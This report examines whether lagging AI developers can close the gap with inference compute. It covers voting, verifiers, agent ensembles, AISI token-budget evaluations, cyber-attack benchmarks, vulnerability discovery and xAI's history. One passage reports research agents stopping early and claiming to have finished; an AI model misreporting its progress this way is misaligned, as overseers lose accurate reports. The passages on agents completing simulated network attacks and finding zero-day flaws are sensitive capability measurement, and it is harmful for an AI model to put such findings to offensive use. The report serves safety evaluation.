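In the simplest method, a developer runs a single model several times on the same question and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The answers must be short enough to match exactly, like numbers or multiple-choice letters, because two essays are almost never identical.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The other 30% of its answers are wrong and never repeat. The table shows how often the vote is right in this case and when the 30% and 40% are swapped.

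| Attempts | Right answer 30%, main wrong answer 40% | Right answer 40%, main wrong answer 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 36% | 57% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The first few votes help even in the bad case, because they eliminate the scattered answers. With more votes, each answer's share settles near the probability that the model gives it, so the 40% answer wins more reliably.

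*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that voting always converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions for which that answer is right, while coverage, the share of questions with at least one right attempt, keeps rising. The paper analyses 256 attempts by a one-billion-parameter Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 attempts and then hardly improved, although coverage rose to 88%. Only 20% of the problems had a right answer in more than half of the attempts, but the right answer often won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

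Most benchmarks mix questions on which voting helps with questions on which it hurts. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that the overall score can switch between rising and falling infinitely many times as votes are added. In *SSRL* (2025), extra votes helped only marginally on questions that require looking up facts, perhaps because the same wrong answers kept recurring. A lagging developer can use voting to remove a weak model's occasional errors, but not the errors it makes consistently.

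### Tests that let wrong answers through

A developer can test programs, but tests that check too little will pass some wrong ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) shows how this limits a weak model. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned every number into a whole number but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

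Suppose each attempt has a probability c of being correct and f of being wrong but passing the tests, and that correct programs always pass. If the developer submits the first program that passes, the chance of submitting a correct one within k attempts is

c/(c + f) × (1 − (1 − c − f)^k)

With c at 10% and f at 5%, the laggard has a 54% chance of getting the program right after ten attempts, and more attempts can never raise that above 67%. It therefore can't match a stronger model that gets the program right 75% of the time on its first attempt, however much compute it uses.

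To measure this limit, Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, to accept or reject attempts. They then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests, which programs from weaker models failed more often. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match GPT-4o.

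Wrong programs can also do harm. If the harm from submitting one is four times the benefit of submitting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this part of the study. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where false passes are more common. For some models, however, the rate of false passes rose only slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

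These models and tasks date from 2024, but the formula still applies. Better tests raise the ceiling by lowering f. Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open how well model-written tests would work.

### Grading models

A grading model reads an attempt and estimates whether it is correct. A developer can train one on attempts labelled right or wrong, or prompt a general language model to grade. If the grader only chooses among existing attempts, accuracy cannot exceed coverage, as *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out.

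Graders often give a right and a wrong attempt the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model gave both the same score in 88 of 100 trials.

Their remedy is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the language model assigns to each before it writes one. If a grader gives a score of 5 a probability of 60% and a score of 4 a probability of 40%, the weighted average is 4.6. If the probabilities for another attempt are 90% and 10%, the average is 4.9. An ordinary grader would write 5 for both. With weighted averages and a 20-point scale, the correct attempt at the database task scored higher in 77 of 100 trials and lower in 23. Across many pairs of attempts at other tasks, averaging over three separate criteria raised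 accuracy to 78%, so the grader still scored the wrong attempt higher more than a fifth of the time.

Training a grader can help much more on some tasks. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), a trained grader chose among 32 attempts at Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles with both right and wrong attempts, the grader's error rate was 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. But anyone can check a Countdown solution with simple arithmetic, so this result is weak evidence about open-ended work.

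Developers can also combine several weak graders, as *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does in a system called Weaver. For one set of college-level questions, the paper's fitted curves level off at about 72% for voting, 84% for Weaver and 99% for coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples.

Rare right answers are especially hard to pick out. For his Oxford thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Bradley Brown (2025) read some of the solutions in which Llama models reached the right answer to competition mathematics problems they solved less than 10% of the time. Only a third of these solutions used sound reasoning. A grader that correctly rejects bad reasoning would discard the rest, even though their answers are right.

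### Choosing among code edits

Brown also built CodeMonkeys, a system for fixing the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The system could not see the hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct, so it had to choose its own answer:

1. A cheap model reads the project's code and picks out the relevant files.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten candidate edits, each with its own test, and revises them after seeing the results of running the code.
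3. The system runs all ten tests on all ten edits and keeps the three edits that pass the most.
4. Claude writes further tests to tell these three apart, then picks one.

Picking an edit at random would have fixed 45.8% of the issues. Voting by tests alone fixed 53.0%, and letting Claude choose directly among all ten edits fixed 52.0%. The full procedure fixed 57.4%, about halfway between random choice and the 69.8% coverage.

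The whole run cost about $2,290, or $4.60 per issue. The last selection step accounted for only 5.8% of this and writing the tests for another 19%, although the tests also helped Claude improve its edits.

The table compares this result with three others. In one, Brown's selector chose among the final edits of CodeMonkeys and four leading rival systems. The last two rows come from Kwok and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade attempts by stronger models. The attempts were by GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and by three different models on SWE-bench Verified.

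| Attempts to choose from | Average attempt | After selection | Coverage | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten edits by CodeMonkeys | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| One edit from each of five systems | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |
| Five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| One attempt from each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The 2026 results show that a weaker model can usefully grade a stronger one. They don't show that selection now recovers more of the gap, but the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. The gap is smaller because the average attempt is much better.

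The gains also shrink when measured against the best member of a mixed group. The best of Brown's five systems fixed 62.8% of the issues alone, so combining them added only 3.4 points. A laggard could have gained more by switching to a better model, since OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of 71.7% without any such selection. The three-model group gained 1.4 points over its best member, Claude Opus 4.5.

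### Mixing models or repeating one

A model can also write a new answer based on several others, which may be better than any of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, did this with six open-weight models:

1. Each model answers the request separately.
2. Each model reads all six answers and writes an improved one.
3. One model reads the six improved answers and writes the final response.

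This takes 13 model calls, seven of which include six earlier answers in the prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests, the ensemble scored 65.1% and GPT-4o scored 57.5%. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. In a separate comparison, having a model write a new answer worked much better than having it choose an existing one.

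Wang and colleagues concluded that using a variety of models improves results. A two-stage version scored 61.3% with answers from six different models, against 56.7% with six answers from a single model.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its method, Self-MoA, takes several answers from the best model and has a model combine them. With six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the original six models, Self-MoA scored 65.7%, while the mixed group scored 59.1%. Wang and colleagues' own results also supported this conclusion. Their figure of 56.7% matches the result for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, a weaker source of answers. When all six answers came from WizardLM, they got 63.8%, more than the mixture scored.

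Li and colleagues then tested about 70 combinations of models and sampling settings on each of three benchmarks. Better and more varied answers both improved the result, but quality mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as variety, so mixing in weaker models tends to hurt. After 30 answers from one model, adding a second model raised accuracy by around two points if it was about equally good, but lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points if it was five points worse.

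Mixing did win narrowly on a test that combined general knowledge, code and mathematics, where a different model was strongest in each subject. The best mixture beat repeated sampling of the best all-round model by 0.35 points. But a system set in advance to use the right model for each subject did better than any mixture.

Self-MoA is useful to a lagging developer because it needs only one good model. WizardLM scored 53.1% on its own, high enough that combining its answers lifted it above a single answer from GPT-4o.

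Such systems can be expensive to run, as results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, show. The company Poetiq makes many calls to other companies' models to work out and refine a solution. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq built on Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release, without training a model of its own. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that Poetiq's system scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. The best single commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, about 16 points lower at roughly one-fourteenth of the price.

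*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls such refinement loops the defining theme of the year. These puzzles suit the approach because each comes with solved examples that a system can test its ideas on. But the advantage was short-lived. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 85% as a single model, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page.

### When selection helps a laggard

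Combining models works best when their errors are independent. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the vote stays at 70%. Bay and Yearick use a standard formula from survey statistics to express how many independent votes a group is worth:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

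Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The cited average correlation for nine models acting as judges is about 0.39, which makes them equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.6 independent votes.

Letting models discuss a question can make their errors more alike. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four AI agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence they shared favoured the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

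Selecting an answer must also take less compute than solving the problem directly. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) notes that a grader can beat majority voting because it answers the question better than the original model. A developer with such a grader could have it answer directly and skip the weaker model's attempts. In tests on questions about videos, some graders did select well, and one beat voting by almost eight points, but the order of the answers swayed weak graders.

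Grading takes more compute as the number of attempts grows. Comparing every pair among 20 attempts takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce that number by comparing each attempt mainly with a few early leaders. With three leaders, their formula gives 74 comparisons, but in their main experiments they repeated each comparison eight times for each of three criteria. Grading this much is worthwhile only if the grader is much cheaper to run than the model that makes the attempts, or if a correct result is very valuable.

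A benchmark that rewards style can make a weak system look like a strong one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Li and colleagues list a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, with extra training on preferences, at 76.7%, which is 19 points above GPT-4o and well above the six-model ensemble. The ranking also changes without the adjustment for length, with WizardLM alone scoring 62.3% and the ensemble that included it scoring 59.8%. The ensemble's win over GPT-4o is therefore good evidence that the judge preferred its answers, but poor evidence that six weaker models had matched GPT-4o at solving hard problems.

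## AI agents given very large budgets on hard tasks

Most of the experiments on repeated attempts used tasks that a model can finish in a single answer. Other tasks, such as rebuilding a program or attacking a simulated company network, can take hundreds of steps. A lagging developer can let a weaker model work on such a task for much longer than a leader's model would need, but this helps only if the weaker model keeps making progress.

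A language model works as an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next command. One pass through the loop is a turn. A run ends when the agent stops or reaches a limit on turns, time or tokens.

Token budgets for agents look enormous because they count text that the model rereads at every turn. Most of these tokens are cached, meaning the system reuses stored calculations and needs little new compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 million tokens per task, but in one run only about 3 million were uncached. Long runs also produce more text than a model can read at once, so the model periodically replaces the older text with a summary.

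A developer can use a larger budget to extend a run, restart the agent after it stops, or run several agents in parallel and keep the best result. A longer run builds on earlier work, including any early mistakes. A fresh run may take a better approach, but it has to repeat the groundwork.

### Curves instead of scores

The broadest comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran ten times per task with the same simple agent software and could submit up to 999 answers per run. The software reported each answer's score in half the runs and only confirmed that the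 answer was saved in the other half.

For each token budget, the researchers calculated the share of runs that had produced a correct answer within it. Plotting this share against the budget gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the limit in this study. The last two columns compare one run at that limit with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

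| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
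| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance leveled off before 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems.

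These results apply to a user who can recognise a correct answer, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

### Newer models pull further ahead

The study also used earlier AISI results on 71 short security exercises, which ten models had attempted with up to 50 million tokens each. All ten were still improving at the limit. Newer models almost always gained more from a larger budget, so the gap between generations widened as the budget grew. The gap also tended to widen on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where the correlation between a model's newness and its gains is equivalent to the newer model gaining more in 12 of 15 pairs. On the other three benchmarks,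 a model's age was only weakly related to how much it gained.

McFadyen and colleagues then distinguished three ways a newer model can be better: it can solve tasks that older models cannot (reach), solve the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or use fewer tokens to solve them (efficiency). They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solved it. A lagging developer can make up for poor efficiency with longer runs and for poor reliability with more runs, but a task beyond its model's reach may stay unsolved at any budget the developer can afford.

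On tasks that every model could solve, older models needed only modestly more tokens. The fitted estimates imply that the oldest model, which was ten months to a year older than the newest, needed about 2.5 times as many output tokens on the security exercises, 1.6 times as many on TerminalBench and 1.3 times as many on SWE-Bench Pro. But only 27 of the 71 security exercises were solvable by every model, and the estimates imply that the newest model could solve about 49 percentage points more of the 71 than the oldest could. Many tasks stayed out of the older models' reach even with 50 million tokens.

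However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

AISI also expresses the gap as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. It gives horizons on the security exercises for one unnamed recent model and for the current frontier.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
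|---|---|---|
| Recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |

With 20 times the tokens, the weaker model could complete longer tasks than the frontier model could on the small budget. If its time horizon grew steadily between the two budgets, about six times the tokens would have been enough to match the frontier model's small-budget result. But when both models had 50 million tokens, the weaker model's horizon was ten hours shorter than the frontier model's 14 hours, compared with 80 minutes shorter on the small budget. The ratio between their horizons grew only from 3 to 3.5. If the same trend continued, which is far from certain, the weaker model would need about 400 million tokens to reach 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest exercise in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes an expert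 12 hours.

Models older than these may not benefit as much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found smaller gains in models from before November 2025. Many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work, planned poorly or failed to recover from errors.

### A simulated network attack

The hardest test in the comparison is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) describes the attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

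McFadyen and colleagues compared five models, allowing each up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, levelled off after completing few of the steps. Three later models, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still progressing when they reached that limit. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps.

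In AISI's tests, no model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had managed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A large budget was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Extra tokens did little for Sonnet 4.5, which could not get past the early stages. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per run, so cost was not a serious obstacle.

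### One long run or several

Whether to extend a run or start another depends partly on why short runs fail. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each short run has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short runs use as many tokens as one long run and succeed at least once 72% of the time. But if short runs always succeed on 5% of the tasks and never on the rest, 25 of them still solve only 5%.

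Liu and colleagues calculated what independent runs are worth when software can score every result. Suppose one user makes n runs with an agent, another makes m runs with the same agent, and each keeps the best. Any of the n + m results is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first user wins with probability n/(n + m). An Elo lead of d points corresponds to a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Setting the two equal gives

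d = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many runs therefore add 400 points on any task. This figure compares an agent only with itself, so it does not show how many runs a weaker agent needs to beat a stronger one.

Liu and colleagues compared four agents against this rate on 14 open-ended tasks, such as speeding up code or packing shapes into a grid. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in the length of a run, but all gained less at the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, the change came at about 38 million tokens. Three parallel runs sharing 100 million tokens rated 264 points above a single long run and 355 points above ten short ones. The best split varied by task, so a user would have to measure it. Gains may slow because an agent commits to an approach early and rarely reconsiders it. The best human programmers kept improving for days on contest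 problems and eventually overtook the agents.

Parallel runs seem to help older models more than newer ones. On all five benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into ten runs, probably because they got more out of one long run. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A lagging developer can therefore narrow the gap somewhat with parallel runs, but longer runs may widen it if the leader extends its own runs too.

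The best result for a weak model comes from combining teamwork and selection. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) organised 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model into ten separate teams and kept the best team's work. At equal cost, the teams beat a frontier model on six of 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics processors. A verifier scored every attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found across ten models that parallel runs without a verifier have the same selection gap as repeated answers.

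### Plateaus that come from the test

A curve can also flatten because the test limits the agent's turns or time, which McFadyen and colleagues warn can look like a limit on ability. They add that differences between leading models are often clearer at high compute. But removing the limit can also help a lagging developer. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) let 26 models take as many turns as they needed on tasks in cyber threat intelligence, the analysis of information about attackers. The two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest closed models, and one did so at less than a tenth of their cost.

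Agents often stop before they have to. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen et al., 2026) examined 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks. In 66% of the runs, the agent ended the work itself, typically after about a third of the allotted time. In most of these cases, the agent claimed to have finished. But other runs by the same model that had a similar score when it stopped, and continued, gained another 4.8 points on average.

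Restarting agents that quit raised the average score by 4.4 points out of 100 without exceeding the original time limit. Replacing an agent that was still working with a fresh one lowered the score by 5.8 points. Agents quitting early accounted for 28% of the late flattening in the average curve, so some of the apparent limit on these agents came from unused budget.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

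In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic restricted access to the model, which raised the question of whether smaller models could have found the same flaws.

The security company AISLE tested eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two of the flaws, giving each model only the relevant piece of code. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

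These results test whether models recognise flaws, and Fort acknowledges that they do not show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. The models were also poor at recognising safe code. When AISLE gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false reports in a project with 100,000 functions. AISLE sells a system that works with models from several companies, so it has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

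Semgrep, another security company, argued that AISLE's prompts had revealed too much. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two flaws, with eight trials per model for each flaw. When the models had to search the whole file, they named the right function as the main problem in only 3 of 80 trials. When given only the faulty FreeBSD function, three flagship models found the flaw in all 24 trials, and Qwen 3.6-plus, which Semgrep counts as open source, found it in seven of eight. But Semgrep used a simple prompt, and the flagship models also did badly on whole files, so the test provides little evidence about what a weaker model can do in a well-designed system with a large budget.

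Other attempts used more elaborate methods. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fully reproduced three of five sets of findings and GPT-5.4 reproduced two, at less than $30 per file. That is cheap for one suspicious file, but scanning a project with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) also reports reproducing Mythos findings and discovering new flaws, using older commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The security researcher who wrote it credits the software he built to organise the search.

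A weaker model can also beat a stronger one at finding one type of flaw. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model found more of the known access-control flaws than Mythos did and raised fewer false alarms, at $4.29 per run. But Mythos was searching for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded Mythos's results differently. Semgrep also included its own product in the comparison.

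The clearest comparison for open-ended searches is *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which gave every model the same number of output tokens to look for flaws in 12 parts of Windows. Three flagship models found 116, 56 and 25 distinct flaws, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. DeepSeek's model found 19 at about $11 per flaw, and its total cost was a twentieth of that of the flagship that found 25. On that flagship's budget, it could have searched for much longer, although it might have kept finding the same flaws. A laggard may therefore do well with a cheap model if any usable flaw will do, but perhaps not if it needs the particular flaws that only the leader's model finds.

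### Testing for danger at more than one budget

Safety testers use tests like these to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A low score on a small budget understates what a well-funded user could do with the same model. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates their abilities. Raising the limit costs little per task. AISI's security runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so $10,000 would pay for roughly 1,000 runs.

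AISI and Irregular recommend also calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If runs cost $10 each and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. This figure usually falls as the budget per run grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. It indicates an attacker's costs better than a success rate does.

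McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets and comparing model generations at equal budgets. The budget can change the apparent pace of progress as well as a model's score. AISI estimated that frontier time horizons were growing about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a five-month doubling time on the smaller budget would be about three months on the larger one.

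Testers may also need to re-evaluate older models, because falling token prices make larger budgets affordable. A score that has clearly levelled off as the budget grows, like Sonnet 4.5's in the simulated attack, is more reassuring than a low score on a small budget. But this shows only that more tokens did not improve the score with the agent software AISI used.

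## SpaceX, a laggard rich in computing power

Experiments can hold everything except compute fixed, but only on a small scale. The closest thing to a multibillion-dollar test is the history of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI and Google. xAI started years late, and its main advantage was building data centres faster than its rivals. According to Peers in *What SpaceX’s Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 for $250 billion in shares. SpaceX now calls its AI unit SpaceXSI.

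### Two years to the frontier

In 2024 xAI turned a factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus and had the first cluster of chips running in 122 days. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors, puts the usual time for a new 100-megawatt site at about two years. SpaceX's spending on AI research and development rose from $1.18 billion in 2024 to $5.06 billion in 2025.

Grok 3 came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 15 times as much as Grok 2 and 12 times Epoch's rough figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers from unnamed models.

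Grok 4 followed in July, trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had on Grok 3. That meant reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025).

These figures aren't quite consistent. If both models had the same amount of pretraining, as xAI's launch slides indicated, Grok 4 should have taken about 1.8 times as much compute as Grok 3 (2 units against 1.1), but Epoch AI's estimates differ by only 9%. xAI also said that Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, which would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying that by 1.8 gives a number close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so its estimate for Grok 3 may be too high. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are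 often vague.

xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 26.9% for the next best model. Grok 4 Heavy is a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents on each question, so part of the lead came from extra inference compute. Grok 4 also got every question right on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which TBPN Digest takes as a sign that the questions had leaked into its training data.

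Grok 4's lead lasted about a month, until GPT-5 matched it with far less training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

### Behind again

SpaceX released Grok 4.5, its largest model at the time, in July 2026. In August it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. On the day SpaceX announced this, Musk told Cursor's staff that the AI unit had fallen behind, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

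The New York Times reported on 23 November that Musk had told SpaceX employees the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it could earn more by renting out computing power than by using all of it for its own products. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". (A GPU is the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models.) A fuller account in Chinese, IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), adds that in August Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November the head of the AI unit told a staff meeting several times that SpaceX was behind Anthropic.

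Outsiders agree that Grok is behind, which matters because managers sometimes exaggerate a gap to make people work harder. An analyst at Morningstar told the Times that Grok was not a leading model. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) reports that Grok had 3% of web traffic to chatbots in May, against 65% for ChatGPT and 22% for Google's Gemini. Traffic depends on habit and marketing as well as ability, and none of this evidence shows how much more compute SpaceX would need to catch up.

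The rental business grew very quickly over the same months.

| Customer | Monthly payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms filed by June 2026 | $1.25 billion | through May 2029 |
| Anthropic, terms filed in October 2026 | about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | into 2029 |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Unnamed customer | $1.11 billion | from 1 December 2026 |

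The first row comes from SpaceX's prospectus. The second comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with SpaceX's filings. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion in total and expected to have all the capacity in December. The Google figure comes from a securities filing described in The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*, although the Times reported about $800 million. SpaceX's finance chief announced the last deal at a conference, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

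SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion that quarter, equal to roughly two-thirds of that revenue.

### Compute, or something else?

xAI joined the leading group unusually fast, largely because of its compute. The most important methods were already public, and several of its founders had worked at Google and OpenAI, which also helped. But few companies have gone from nothing to a record score in two years, and it is hard to see how xAI could have done so with an ordinary budget.

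Compute did not keep SpaceX at the frontier. In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Leading developers publish little about their compute, so larger runs may well have taken place, but SpaceX was clearly not short of chips. Its computing capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026, according to SiliconANGLE.

A single company's history can't isolate the cause, however, and several other things went wrong at the same time.

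**Renting out the chips.** SpaceX could not train Grok on the chips it rented to Anthropic, but the rentals began too late to be the main cause of Grok's lag. They started in May 2026, and Peers had reported in April that xAI couldn't catch up with the leaders in coding. SpaceX also told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and its customers. The rentals may have slowed a recovery since then, particularly after the contracts grew in the autumn.

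According to the Times, xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. Executives suggested renting out the rest, but Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres. The unused capacity seems to be more important evidence than the rentals, because it means that SpaceX never fully tried to make up for weaker methods with compute. It also suggests that using more compute itself requires good methods, since engineers must know how to keep hundreds of thousands of chips busy on one model.

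Even a record training run accounts for only part of a developer's research spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. SpaceX spent $5.06 billion on all its AI research and development. The figures aren't directly comparable, because SpaceX owns many of its chips and spreads their cost over years. Still, xAI may have had the largest single run but a smaller research programme. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes how leading companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find better training recipes before they commit to a long run. If those experiments gave the leaders their advantage, part of xAI's mistake was using too little of its compute for them.

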